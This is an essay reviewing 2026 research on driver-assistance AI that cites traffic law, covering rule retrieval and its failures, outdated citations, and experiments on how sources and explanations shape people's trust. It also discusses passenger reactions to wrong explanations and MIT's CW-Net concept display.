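*DriveMCP* (Nadiri, Cina and Rad, 2026) describes a driver-assistance system that mostly gives advice but can sometimes intervene. It records both the law and the facts behind each piece of advice. A vision-language model answers set questions about each camera image, such as what a speed sign shows. A parser converts the answers into typed facts, each with a fixed name and kind of value, such as speed_limit_kph = 80. Each fact also has a confidence score, a timestamp and a record of whether it came from the vision-language model, other sensors, the map or the car's electronics.

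When something relevant changes, as when the car crosses a border, the system queries separate servers for traffic rules, weather and the condition of the vehicle. The rules server scores each document d against the query q:

S(q, d) = (1 − λ) BM25(q, d) + λ cos(φ(q), φ(d))

BM25 is a standard keyword score that gives more credit for rarer words. The second term is the cosine similarity of the two texts' vectors, φ(q) and φ(d). The weight λ ranges from 0, where only the words count, which suits a search for a sign code or a statutory phrase, to 1, where only the meaning counts, which suits a query such as "right-of-way at a roundabout". The right λ depends on the collection because BM25 scores can be far larger than 1, while cosine similarity is at most 1. Nadiri and colleagues tune λ separately for statutes and sign tables.

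The documents come in rule packs, one or more for each jurisdiction. Each pack has a version number and a hash, a short code computed from its contents that changes if anyone edits them. Every answer from the server includes the version. If the car's settings require a newer pack than the one a passage came from, the server lowers its confidence and the system gives more cautious advice. When passages conflict, statutes outrank official sign tables, which outrank other guidance.

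A separate safety check decides whether the system only speaks or also intervenes. It computes a minimum gap to the vehicle ahead:

d_min = v·t + v²/(2μg) + d₀

Here v is the car's speed, t a reaction time of 0.7 seconds, μ the grip of the road, g the acceleration due to gravity and d₀ a buffer of 2 metres. At 72 km/h the minimum gap is about 45 metres on a road with μ = 0.7 and about 67 metres on a slippery one with μ = 0.4. The system may intervene only if the real gap is smaller than the minimum and a risk score favours acting over warning by a set margin, and this decision doesn't use traffic law.

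The published numbers for this check are inconsistent. The risk score r cannot exceed 1, so the advantage of acting over warning, which is 0.4r − 0.55 with the listed constants, is always negative. By these numbers the system would never intervene, yet Nadiri and colleagues report 1.8 interventions per 10 km in one scenario. An engineer who relied on the published description would be wrong about when the system takes over, which is a good reason to log what it actually does.

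DriveMCP logs the events it detected, the tools it called and their outputs, the identifier and position of each retrieved passage, the final explanation, and the safety calculation with its result. The log shows that the system had a passage before it gave its advice, but not that the passage affected the advice.

Nadiri and colleagues tested the system in CARLA, a driving simulator. In one scenario, the car crosses a border where the units, the signs and the side of the road change. Infractions include speeding, illegal turns and failing to stop or yield.

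| Version | Infractions per 10 km | Seconds to give advice |
|---|---|---|
| Vision-language model alone | 0.9 | 0.61 |
| Model with retrieved text | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| Tools without the safety check | 0.3 | 0.27 |
| Full system | 0.2 | 0.31 |

When the researchers removed retrieval from the full system's rules server, infractions rose from 0.2 back to 0.9, as many as with the model alone. This is fairly strong evidence that the retrieved rules improved compliance in this scenario. But these are averages over only ten runs, and the gap between 0.3 and 0.2 is too small to conclude much about the safety check. The experiments used just three rule packs, covering Germany and Britain, and the sample pack that accompanies the paper is small and synthetic. The right passage is easier to find in a small collection, so these results may not carry over to a search through a complete traffic code.

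### When the search returns the wrong provision

A legal provision can share words with the description of a driving scene and still not apply to it. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (Jian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a work zone, where a keyword search may return general speed-limit provisions and miss the specific duties to slow down and follow temporary traffic control. The car would then drive through the work zone too fast while citing a real law on a relevant subject, and a passenger would probably see nothing wrong with the citation.

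Simple search methods often seem to miss relevant rules. Cai and colleagues compared searches on 20 hard Boston scenarios and counted how often each found every relevant rule. BM25 keyword search succeeded in 12, their reproduction of LLaDA's method in 11, and their own DriveReg search in all 20. The perfect score needs some caution because they describe their dataset as "annotated with retrieved traffic rules". If DriveReg's search helped to choose the reference rules, it had an advantage.

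Jian and colleagues retrieve traffic laws by matching conditions instead of wording. They drew up a taxonomy of 227 scene features, such as road types, markings and weather, and split five Chinese legal documents into 310 provisions. Each provision has tags for the conditions under which it applies, and each scene has tags for its features. The system retrieves a provision only if the scene has all of the provision's tags. For a work zone on a city street at night, it would retrieve a provision tagged "urban road" and "work zone", but not one tagged "freeway" and "work zone".

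Assigning the tags is difficult for a language model. Without special training, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, found 96% of the correct tags, but only 19% of the tags it assigned were correct. It seems to add tags for things that usually occur together, so a provision mentioning traffic lights also gets the tag "intersection". Jian and colleagues trained a short set of adjustable vectors for each tag, which the model reads along with the provision. This raised the share of assigned tags that were correct to 76%, and the model still found almost as many of the correct tags. The F1 score, which combines the two measures, was 0.804, compared with 0.513 for the best alternative, a standard form of RAG.

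They then had the model turn the retrieved provisions into driving requirements for 896 combinations of scene features and compared the results with requirements that people derived. Word overlap, again measured as an F1 score, was 0.733 for things a driver must do and 0.772 for things a driver must not do, while the best alternatives scored 0.364 and 0.390. The paper's abstract gives the three improvements as 29.1%, 36.9% and 38.2%, but these are differences in F1 points. In relative terms, the overlap for requirements was roughly double that of the best alternatives.

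The scene tags in this test came with the dataset. On the road, they would come from the car's perception system, and one missing tag is enough for the strict matching rule to exclude a provision. If the cameras miss a work-zone sign, the search leaves out the work-zone rules without warning.

A search can also return only part of the right provision. de Martim (2026), in *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity*, points out that a legal clause separated from the text that governs it can suggest a rule that doesn't exist. DriveReg is exposed to this problem because it trims paragraphs to five sentences, which may leave out an exception. Checking a decision against the retrieved text cannot reveal a rule that the search missed. The validators in *MILD* (2026), another design for driver assistance, test each decision against the same rules the search returned, so they can catch only violations of those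 rules.

### Outdated rules, misread signs and other causes

A correct legal citation can become wrong within a year if the law changes. Bui and Tran Minh (2026), in *Vietnamese Legal Ontology*, traced the citations in 78,361 published answers to legal questions in Vietnam and found that 36% of the answers now cite a law that is no longer in force. Another 2,525 citations that they had verified point to an article number with different content in the current law. A reader who looked up one of these numbers today would find a real article that doesn't support the answer. De Martim argues that similarity between texts cannot show which version was in force on a particular date. That requires a record of dates and amendments, and DriveMCP's versioned rule packs are a modest step towards one.

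An inquiry into last year's crash generally needs last year's rules, so always citing the newest law would also be a mistake. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, tested nine language models on Chinese civil cases decided after a new code took effect in 2021. Courts had applied the new code in half of the cases and earlier laws in the other half. On a scale from 0 to 1 for choosing the right provisions in the right version, every model scored above 0.70 on the new-law cases and below 0.25 on the old-law ones. The models correctly identified which law a given provision came from at least 88% of the time, so a lack of knowledge of the old law was not the main cause of the low scores.

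A current and relevant rule still gives the wrong result if the system misreads the road. DriveReg made some of its errors by mistaking solid lane markings for broken ones. A car that made this mistake could quote the rule on broken lines accurately while crossing a solid one. In DriveMCP's cross-border scenario, corrupting 10% of the speed-limit readings raised infractions from 0.2 to 0.6 per 10 km. A checker would need the camera image or a log of the facts the system used to find such an error, because comparing the justification with the statute would not expose it.

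A driving system that reads a sign correctly may still apply the wrong rule. Luo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning to Regulate*, stress that whether a rule applies depends on how the sign relates to the layout of the lanes, so a limit posted for an exit lane may not apply to a car driving straight on. Interpreting the legal text adds more errors. Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, asked GPT-4.1 to translate 20 rules about solid white lines, drawn from German court decisions, into executable logic. Their best method got 15 right, even though the model was given the text of each rule.

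The hardest failure to notice is a citation of a rule that applies to the situation but did not cause the action. Suppose a car enters a work zone with a 60 km/h limit behind a lorry travelling at 50. It slows to 50 and displays the work-zone rule. The car is obeying that rule, but it slowed to 50 because of the lorry. DriveMCP could produce this mismatch because its interventions depend on the gap to the vehicle ahead, while its explanations cite the traffic code.

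The results for LLaDA also suggest that legal text may have little influence on the planned path. Li and colleagues used LLaDA to guide a planner trained on Singapore roads through scenes from Boston. The average distance between the planned path and a human driver's fell from 0.63 to 0.62 metres, and the collision rate fell from 0.58% to 0.56%. A few paths could have changed a lot without affecting these averages much, but the local rules do not seem to have changed most paths much.

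### Permission and cause

A citation of law can show that an action was permitted, and sometimes that it was required, if the rule is current and applicable and the facts are right, but it cannot show why the car took the action. DriveReg, for example, can output a set of several actions, all of them lawful and safe. Cai and colleagues needed a single action to compare with the plans of another system, Agent-Driver, so they picked one from the set at random. On real scenes from Boston, 98% of these choices were compliant. Correct citations could have accompanied nearly all of them, but would not have explained why each action was chosen over the others in its set.

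At a red light, stopping may be the only lawful option, but the rule may not be why the car stopped, since a model that had only ever imitated human drivers would stop there too. Sometimes every option breaks a rule, as when the only way around an obstacle is across a solid line, and A* is then empty. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) describes "rulebooks", which rank the rules so that a car can break a minor one to satisfy a more important one. A citation of the traffic code would then be incomplete without the ranking, which the car's designers have to supply.

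Compliance, though, may depend only on whether the law permits what the vehicle does. A driver who keeps to the speed limit out of habit obeys it as fully as one who has just read the sign. Jian and colleagues judged 20 automated vehicles on this basis in a field test that added simulated traffic to real roads. Their monitor compared each vehicle's path with requirements derived from the law, without using explanations from the vehicles. It found that 85% of the systems made illegal manoeuvres across lane markings and that more than half failed to yield properly to others with priority. Experts confirmed the findings.

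Compliance can also improve without citations. *TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues, 2026) tested driving planners in simulated scenes, each automatically checked for violations of a particular sign. Standard planners obeyed the sign and reached their destination in only 2.9% to 9.0% of cases. One planner, which retrieved no legal text and gave no reasons, improved from 5.9% to 72.3% after the researchers added the signs to its input and trained it on lawful example drives.

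This is a good reply when the question is whether a car obeyed the law on a past drive. It also makes the citation less important, since a regulator who can compare the car's motion with the law needs the citation only to find the provision faster. Predicting the next drive is harder. The car that followed the lorry through the work zone complied with the limit, but if it returns at night when the road ahead is empty, it will slow down only if the sign or the rule influences its speed.

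## Do people trust an answer more when it shows sources, and are they right to?

A regulator with a recording of a drive can check the car's path against the traffic code, but most people who see a cited justification have only the sentence and the link. Experiments on how they respond have mainly used chatbots and search engines, where researchers can show many people the same answer with and without sources.

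A source can influence a reader as a cue, when the sight of a link makes the answer seem more reliable and the reader never opens it. It can also be a means of checking, when the reader opens the link and compares its contents with the answer. Whether the cue deserves any weight depends on where the system puts its links:

odds(right | link) = odds(right) × P(link | right) / P(link | wrong)

If a system attaches links to 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, seeing a link should double the odds that an answer is right. If it attaches links to every answer, right and wrong answers are equally likely to have one, so a link shouldn't affect a reader's confidence in the answer until they open it.

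### Trust rises, and few people look

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people type ten questions of their own into a website, and ChatGPT answered each in at most three sentences. Depending on their group, participants saw zero, one or five citations, which were either relevant to the answer or taken at random from other people's questions. They rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

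The average trust rating was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. After adjustment for age, education and similar factors, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones by 0.13. The 0.13 gain could easily be chance, although the paper's abstract reports that even random citations increase trust. The gain is calculated from two estimates, each with a standard error of about 0.09, and the analysis treats about 3,000 ratings as independent even though each person gave about ten. There is stronger evidence that people trust answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones.

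Even the relevant links could not have been the basis of the answers, because the researchers sent ChatGPT's finished text to Google and used the top results as citations. Wallat and colleagues call this generate-then-retrieve order unfaithful by design. Participants trusted the answers more because of pages that were not used to produce them, and they could not have learned this from the screen.

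Participants rarely checked the links. They did so for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, or about 10%. Just moving the mouse over the citation number, which displayed the web address, counted as a check. People with more citations were more likely to check at least once; 59 of the 101 people with five citations did so, compared with 24 of the 96 people with one.

Answers that people checked also tended to get lower trust ratings. This is a correlation, although the abstract's wording, that trust decreased when participants checked, suggests cause and effect. People may have checked because they already doubted the answer, as the researchers' own theory predicts, or what they found may have lowered their trust. Those who looked at a random link did not trust later answers less.

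*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, with hypotheses and analysis registered in advance. In it, 4,927 American adults read answers from Google's AI search to nine questions, on subjects such as gun control, vaccines and inflation. Of these, 785 saw the answers with clickable references, and 814 saw the same answers without them. Participants rated each answer on five 7-point scales, including accuracy and completeness, and the researchers averaged the five ratings into a trust score.

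References slightly raised trust (by 0.09 points) and willingness to share the answer (by 0.12 points). Both effects looked highly significant in the main analysis (p < 0.001), but less so in a stricter test that reshuffled people between groups (p = 0.03 and 0.04). References probably do raise trust in AI search, but not by much on average.

Li and Aral also tested wrong references by replacing one link in some answers with a broken or irrelevant one. Trust fell by only 0.02 points, which is indistinguishable from no change. They conclude that references increase trust even when invalid. This is somewhat stronger than their test supports, because they replaced only one link per answer and left any others unchanged. The results of the two experiments are consistent if people overlook a single bad link but sometimes notice when every link is irrelevant.

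One of Google's own answers, to a question about government policy to fight inflation, included measures against deflation, such as higher public spending, and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". References significantly raised trust in that answer, as they did for only two of the other eight questions. With only nine questions, some of this pattern may be due to chance, but the article's title alone should have made readers suspicious.

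More recent work also finds that people seldom use the links. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026), participants hovered over or clicked references less than 25% of the time on every platform. Satisfaction stayed high even on systems with less accurate references. Participants in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) repeatedly said sources mattered to them, but some admitted that opening them felt like too much effort. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) describes users treating citations as a quick sign of truth and not investigating them further.

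### What people do when the answer is wrong

An average trust rating cannot show whether people trust the right answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured separately how people responded to right and wrong answers. In their preregistered experiment, 308 American adults each answered eight factual questions with two options, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil.

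For each question, participants saw a response from an imaginary AI system called Theta, then gave their own answer. Theta was right half the time, which participants did not know. Its answer came alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with three links, or with both. Each participant saw each of these four formats once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. The table shows how often participants' own answers were correct.

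| What Theta showed | Theta was right | Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

The figures for wrong answers are low partly because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong. Theta's false answers often sounded more natural than its true ones. When participants saw only the answer, they accepted 78% of false answers and 67% of true ones.

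Each figure in the table comes from 308 responses, so sampling error is about five points either way. The ten-point gain from sources when Theta was wrong is unlikely to be due to chance. The six-point gain when Theta was right is less certain, and Kim and colleagues don't list it among their significant effects. But the effect of sources on agreement differed significantly between right and wrong answers (p = 0.002), so sources made people more selective about when to follow Theta, while explanations made them follow it more in both cases.

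Still, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link, while 45 opened at least one every time they could. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but didn't open them and 19.5% when there were no links. This is again a correlation, since people chose whether to click, and those who did may have been more careful in general. The small advantage of unopened links over no links may be due to chance, or the links may have prompted people to think for longer.

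Even among those who clicked, nearly two-thirds ended up with the wrong answer, although the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. People can click on a source without finding the right passage or reading it carefully.

These results explain how sources can raise trust and still reduce overreliance. Average trust can rise because of everyone who sees the links, while people accept fewer wrong answers largely because a few use them. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, participants rated the justification for its answer at 2.8 out of 7 without links and 3.9 with them. The links acted as a cue, as in the experiments by Ding and colleagues and by Li and Aral. A minority of participants opened the links, and some of those who did found that Theta was wrong. In written comments, 45 participants said they had gone against Theta when the sources contradicted it.

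Another 29 participants said in their comments that they had rejected answers that came without sources. The researchers had assigned links at random, so a missing link was no evidence against an answer. Rejecting unsourced answers is more reasonable outside the experiment, because a person who cites a source risks having someone check it.

How useful it is to check the sources also depends on what they contain. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports evidence of AI-generated content in about 16% of the sources that generative search engines cited on politics, health and the environment. Such a page may still be accurate, but a reader who consults it may be checking one model's output against another's.

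### An explanation and a source together

Theta's responses with both an explanation and sources most closely resemble a retrieval-grounded justification, because a car's screen or a medical assistant would also show a fluent reason with a link. When Theta was wrong, participants who saw both the explanation and the sources were correct 23.1% of the time, compared with 21.8% for those who saw only the answer. That difference is far too small to count as an improvement. At best, the sources seem to have undone the harm caused by the explanation.

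When Theta was wrong, participants were also more confident in their own answers if they saw an explanation and sources, averaging 5.6 out of 7, compared with 4.9 with the answer alone. The share who wanted to ask a follow-up question fell from 65% to 26%, though people were about as likely to accept the false answer in both cases. They may also have opened fewer links when there was an explanation to read, but that difference was not quite significant.

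An explanation for a wrong answer can help readers if it reveals the error. Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. According to one, more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants were correct 30.3% of the time with contradictory explanations and 16.7% with consistent ones. A driving justification of a dozen words is unlikely to reveal an error this way because it is so short.

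When Theta was right, the combination produced the best result in the table, 79.9%. Whether it helps overall therefore depends on how often the system is right. If that probability is p, the expected share of correct responses is

- 0.799p + 0.231(1 − p) with an explanation and sources;
- 0.734p + 0.318(1 − p) with sources only.

The two are equal when p is about 0.57. For a system that is right 95% of the time, the combination gives 77% and sources alone give 71%, assuming that people would treat a more accurate system as they treated Theta. This is a fair argument for explanations in everyday search, where most answers are right and most mistakes do little harm. It is much weaker in medicine or driving, where the harm from one accepted error can outweigh the benefit of many correct answers.

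The justifications also only looked as if they were based on retrieved sources. The researchers prompted ChatGPT to explain why a given answer was correct, and took the links from a different service, Perplexity. ChatGPT therefore did not use the linked pages to write the text beside them, and again participants could not have known this.

Many people will assume that sources show how a system reached its answer. In an earlier part of the same project, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT and asked them to think aloud. Nine took its responses as an at least partly faithful account of how it had reached its answers, two of them because of the sources. One participant said, "I would think of the citation itself as an explanation". Three others, who all knew a lot about language models, firmly rejected the idea. Opening the link would not correct the mistake, because reading the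 statute can confirm what the law requires but not whether the car used it.

### Making sources easier to check

Whether people check an answer depends on how useful checking is, how much effort it takes and how high the stakes are, according to the research that *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) draws on. A bare link leaves most of the effort to the reader, who has to open a document and find the relevant passage. Several recent experiments reduce that effort.

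In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had people judge details that an AI system had extracted from articles about wildlife conservation, such as where a study took place. About 30% of the details were wrong. Some participants had the full article, some had the three paragraphs that best matched the AI's answer, and others had an explanation from a language model prompted to justify the answer.

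People who read paragraphs quoted from the source were faster than those who read the full article, and about as accurate. The model's explanations also saved time, but people who read them accepted more of the AI's answers and missed more errors. For complicated answers, the full article may still have been the safest choice. The difference between quotes and explanations matters when designing justifications, because readers can check an answer against quoted lines, while a model's explanation may only give them reasons to accept it.

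The order of the evidence can help too. In a small test reported in *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026), people verified claims successfully in 94% of cases when they received sentences one at a time, with the most useful first, and in 74% when they received a preselected set. They read more than they needed in 10% of cases with the ordered sentences and 35% with the preselected set. *Attribution Gradients* (2025) let readers unfold a citation step by step, from a claim to excerpts of the evidence for it, and its 15 participants seemed to understand the evidence better.

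These designs all need a reader who is willing to read something. Another approach is to make the cue itself more informative. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed 21 online workers pairs of answers, with the weaker one drawn from less relevant passages or from the model's parametric memory. Participants chose the answer they trusted more, then saw the same pair again with truthful notes about quality, such as a list of passages supporting the better answer and a warning that the other had "no traceable origin".

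Participants trusted the better answer more in 84 of 300 comparisons without notes and in 165 of 300 with them. The warning about untraceable answers is close to the "model memory" label that Wallat and colleagues propose, so the result is some evidence that people would use such a label. But the study was small, and the notes made it almost obvious which answer to pick. Even with the notes, participants did not favour the better answer in 135 comparisons, sometimes because the weaker one was clearer or more practical. The researchers also knew which answers came from memory, and a deployed system would not have that information.

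### Whether experience corrects misplaced trust

People might learn over time which systems deserve trust, even if they seldom check any single answer. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Students discussed five questions, on subjects such as physics and probability, with a language model that the researchers had secretly instructed to argue for particular answers. On the first four questions, the model always argued for the right answer or always for the wrong one, depending on the student's group.

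In the third experiment, with 420 participants, the model argued for the wrong answer to the fifth question, which the student had already answered correctly and with high confidence. Among students who had learned the correct answer after each earlier conversation, a model that had always been right persuaded 67%, while one that had always been wrong persuaded 21%.

Without that feedback, a model's track record made no significant difference. The model that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded 48% of students, and the one that had been right persuaded 38%. In an earlier experiment without feedback, the rates were almost identical, at 89% and 90%, on questions students were initially unsure about. Trust tended to start high and fall only when people saw evidence of mistakes.

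The models in these experiments cited no sources, and Jones and colleagues told participants not to consult any, so the results don't show what effect citations would have had. They do show that people can talk with a consistently wrong system and fail to notice from its arguments alone. A source could reveal the error, but only if someone read it and found that it contradicted the answer. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, participants who looked at random links kept trusting later answers as much as before, which suggests that glancing at a web address is not enough.

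Passengers in a self-driving car can easily see how it drives, such as whether it stopped for a bus, but they get almost no feedback on whether its stated reasons are true, because a correct stop looks the same either way. The evidence from Jones and colleagues gives little reason to expect passengers to correct their trust in those reasons over many rides.

### When there is no time to read

Checking takes time that people in safety-critical situations may not have. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants averaged 2.1 minutes on a question when they opened a source and 1.1 minutes when they did not. A car at 50 km/h travels more than 800 metres in that extra minute. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) write that people who are uncertain or short of time often rely on trust instead of checking.

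For a passenger who has to react within seconds, a link to the traffic code may therefore make the car's explanation more convincing, but it can't help the passenger catch a mistake before the car acts. We shouldn't assume that the ten-point gain from sources in Kim and colleagues' experiment applies here, because participants had no time limit and the gain came at least partly from those who opened the links. Researchers need separate experiments to find out how passengers respond to explanations during a ride.

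A short quotation on the screen would take less time to read than a linked source, and the results from Irons and colleagues favour quoted passages over generated explanations. But their participants sat at a computer with no traffic to watch. A quotation short enough to read in a moving car might also leave out an exception, such as the one for a bus on the far side of a divided road.

The other option is to check each source before showing it. A system could show a link only after a separate check had confirmed that the source supports the statement, which would make links more common on correct statements than on false ones. By the formula above, a passenger would then be right to trust a statement somewhat more because it has a link, even without opening it. The check would have to be independent of the model that wrote the statement, since a model that misread the road could misjudge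 its own citation in the same way.

Such a screen would still not reliably explain why the car acted unless the check covered causes too. Some true statements would also appear without a link because the check had failed to confirm them. People like the 29 who rejected Theta's unsourced answers might then distrust a car that was right.

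## How do explanations affect passengers in a self-driving car?

Explanations affect how passengers judge a car's driving, even though watching the road and feeling the brakes gives them better evidence. In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025) showed 232 people videos of simulated drives and changed only the explanations. People rated the same driving lower when the explanation was wrong.

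### One drive, three explanations

The researchers, at the University of California, San Diego, made their videos in the CARLA simulator. Each lasted 10 to 30 seconds and showed a situation such as a pedestrian jumping into the road or a tyre going flat at speed. As the car acted, an explanation appeared on the dashboard and a synthetic voice read it aloud. The researchers wrote these explanations themselves, in the style of the BDD-X dataset. Every scene had three versions. When the car braked for a pedestrian, they were

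- accurate: "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road";
- low error, with the wrong reason: "Braking, a cyclist is crossing the road";
- high error, with the wrong action and reason: "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road."

Each participant watched nine scenes in all three versions. The researchers later dropped three of their 27 scenes because the car had driven imperfectly, for example by speeding. The first three rows of the table are average ratings from 0 to 10. The last row is the share of responses in which people said they would rely on the car in that situation instead of taking control.

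| | Accurate | Low error | High error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Comfort relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Confidence in the car's driving ability | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Would rely on the car | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |

People disliked wrong explanations, and their confidence in the driving also fell, by 1.5 points when the explanation gave the wrong reason and by 2.3 points when it also gave the wrong action. Every difference between versions was statistically significant (p < 0.001).

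The effect is probably smaller on a real ride. Participants saw each drive three times with different words, which drew their attention to the words. Afterwards they rated the accuracy of the explanations as more important to their decisions than the car's driving ability (about 3.9 against 3.5 on a 5-point scale), and Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that the design may have encouraged this rating. Participants were also young (average age 23.6), and nobody was in a moving car. Their general trust in self-driving cars hardly changed over the session, although they felt they understood the cars' decisions less well at the end.

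The study had no version without an explanation, so it can't show whether accurate explanations raised confidence, wrong ones lowered it, or both. The researchers sensibly advise companies to deploy explanations that they are confident are accurate, or possibly none at all, though the study didn't test the second option.

### When a wrong explanation is evidence of bad driving

The participants' reaction is reasonable if the explanation and the driving have a common cause. A human driver who brakes for a pedestrian but calls the pedestrian a cyclist may have poor eyesight, which could also affect their driving at the next junction. Similarly, a car's wrong explanation may come from a perception error that also affects its planned path.

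Suppose a car with poor perception gives a wrong explanation in 30% of scenes and a car with good perception does so in 5%. One wrong explanation should multiply the odds that the car has poor perception by six. But if a separate text generator makes mistakes in 10% of scenes regardless of how well the car perceives the road, a wrong explanation is no evidence about the driving. A passenger hears the same words in both cases and has no way to know whether the mistake came from the car's perception or from the text generator.

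Participants seem to have treated the action described in an explanation as a clue to what the car might do. Among the high-error explanations, those describing an action that would have caused a crash lowered confidence in the driving by a further 0.45 points. Comfort fell by 0.38 points, though that drop could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

Kaufman and colleagues suggest that designers could show separate indicators for the explanation system and the driving system, so that a passenger who notices a bad explanation doesn't lose confidence in good driving. They add that separate indicators could mislead people if the two systems are connected. Designers would therefore need to know how much the explanation and the car's trajectory depend on each other before choosing what to display.

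Conversely, passengers can overrate a car's driving when its explanations are good. In RAG-Driver, retrieved scenes greatly improved the wording of justifications but not the prediction of speed, so passengers who judge driving by explanations may think such a car drives better than it does. This inference goes beyond the San Diego results, because the researchers varied whether explanations were true, not how well they read.

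The errors in the videos were also easy to catch, because anyone could see that the person the explanation called a cyclist was a pedestrian. Passengers cannot tell from looking at the road that a statute has been amended, so an outdated citation would probably not lower their confidence. Vague wording such as "braking for someone in the road" would also preserve their confidence by hiding the car's mistake, since it is true of both a pedestrian and a cyclist.

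### Dangerous scenes and difficult scenes

Participants also rated how dangerous each situation would be in the real world and how hard it would be to drive in. For each extra point of danger on the 10-point scale, comfort was 0.43 points lower and the share of people willing to rely on the car was about 7 percentage points lower. For each extra point of difficulty, however, that share was about 6 percentage points higher. The researchers suggest that people in very difficult situations doubt they could do better themselves.

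A wrong reason reduced comfort less in scenes that people considered more dangerous, but more in scenes they considered more difficult. When the stated action was also wrong, neither danger nor difficulty made a significant difference to the loss of comfort. These opposite patterns are a weak basis for design because danger and difficulty were strongly correlated (r = 0.69), and the analysis separated their effects using average ratings for only 24 scenes.

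### An explanation that lowered trust for good reason

An explanation can be most useful when it makes a person trust the car less. Eoin Kenny and colleagues at MIT and the self-driving company Motional built CW-Net (Concept-Wrapper Network), a system whose explanations had this effect on a test track. They published it in Nature in September 2026, according to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*.

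The car's planner is a neural network that turns sensor data into an internal summary of the scene and then chooses a trajectory. CW-Net sits between these two steps and converts the summary into probabilities for a small set of concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". The final step must use those concepts to choose the trajectory, and a display shows them to the person in the car. The researchers trained CW-Net on 130 million labelled examples and also trained it to imitate the original planner's decisions. Tomov (2026), a Motional engineer and one of the paper's senior authors, reports in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* that driving capability changed by less than 1%.

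CW-Net explains the car's behavior by displaying concepts, without retrieving sources or writing sentences. Its advantage over a written justification is that these concepts help determine the car's trajectory. A module that only read the same concepts from the planner could produce an identical display without affecting the car.

In one test, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone. The safety driver blamed the cone, but the car still stopped after the researchers removed it. The display had shown "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no vehicle ahead. This was the planner's actual reason for stopping, because it was responding to a vehicle that did not exist. The driver's explanation was more plausible but wrong. Like this driver, the people who wrote the reasons in BDD-X had to infer them from what they could observe.

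In another test, the car stopped whenever it approached a cyclist, and the driver assumed that the planner was stopping it. But the display showed a low value for the cyclist concept. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* explains that the car's perception system had detected the cyclist, but the researchers' experimental planner was not set up to receive information about cyclists. A backup braking system was stopping the car. After seeing the display, the driver rightly became more cautious around the cyclist.

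The cyclist test also shows that CW-Net's explanations may be faithful to the planner without covering everything that can move or stop the vehicle. Tomov writes that if the car brakes, it does so because a concept triggered it. In this test, a system outside the planner applied the brakes, so no concept on the display could have caused the stop. The display showed that the planner was ignoring the cyclist, and the researchers had to investigate further to learn what had stopped the car.

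The Rundown also reports two online studies, one with nine Motional experts and 30 non-experts, and another that analysed data from 99 people and compared concept explanations with a display of speed and steering. In both, concept explanations helped people predict the car's behaviour. Prediction is a better measure than comfort because a prediction can be marked right or wrong. However, a person was driving the car in the larger study's public-road recordings, and the team tested only one type of planner in a limited set of situations. The results also don't establish that the explanations would prevent crashes.

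Tomov contrasts CW-Net with natural-language explanations, which may be easy to understand even when they are inaccurate. This is a fair argument for the design, but the 99-person study compared CW-Net with speed and steering information, so it does not show that concepts help people more than a written explanation would.

### Before a takeover, during the ride and afterwards

Some automated cars need a person to take over when they reach their limits. At that point, an explanation has to arrive within seconds to be useful, and a wrong one could do harm. Kaufman and colleagues warn that someone who has lost trust because of a bad explanation may take control at the wrong moment, though they did not test takeovers. The most useful explanation is probably a short statement of what the car is about to do, such as "merging right", because the driver can compare it with the road before the car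 moves.

CW-Net produces its concepts in real time, together with the trajectory, but The Rundown notes that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities. A commercial display would also have to avoid distracting them. The concepts helped most clearly when drivers met a similar situation again. A safety driver who has learned that the planner ignores cyclists can slow down or take control earlier when another cyclist appears. A robotaxi passenger with the same information can do little besides end the ride or choose not to take another.

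After a ride or a crash, people have time to read a cited law and compare it with the recording. But they first need to know who or what was controlling the car. When one of Waymo's new Ojai robotaxis hit several parked vehicles in California in early 2026, some people blamed the driving system before it emerged that a person had been driving, according to Carscoops' *You Can Now Chat To Waymo’s Newest Robotaxi*. Even a faithful explanation of the planner's decisions would have been irrelevant to that crash.

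### Asking the car why it stopped

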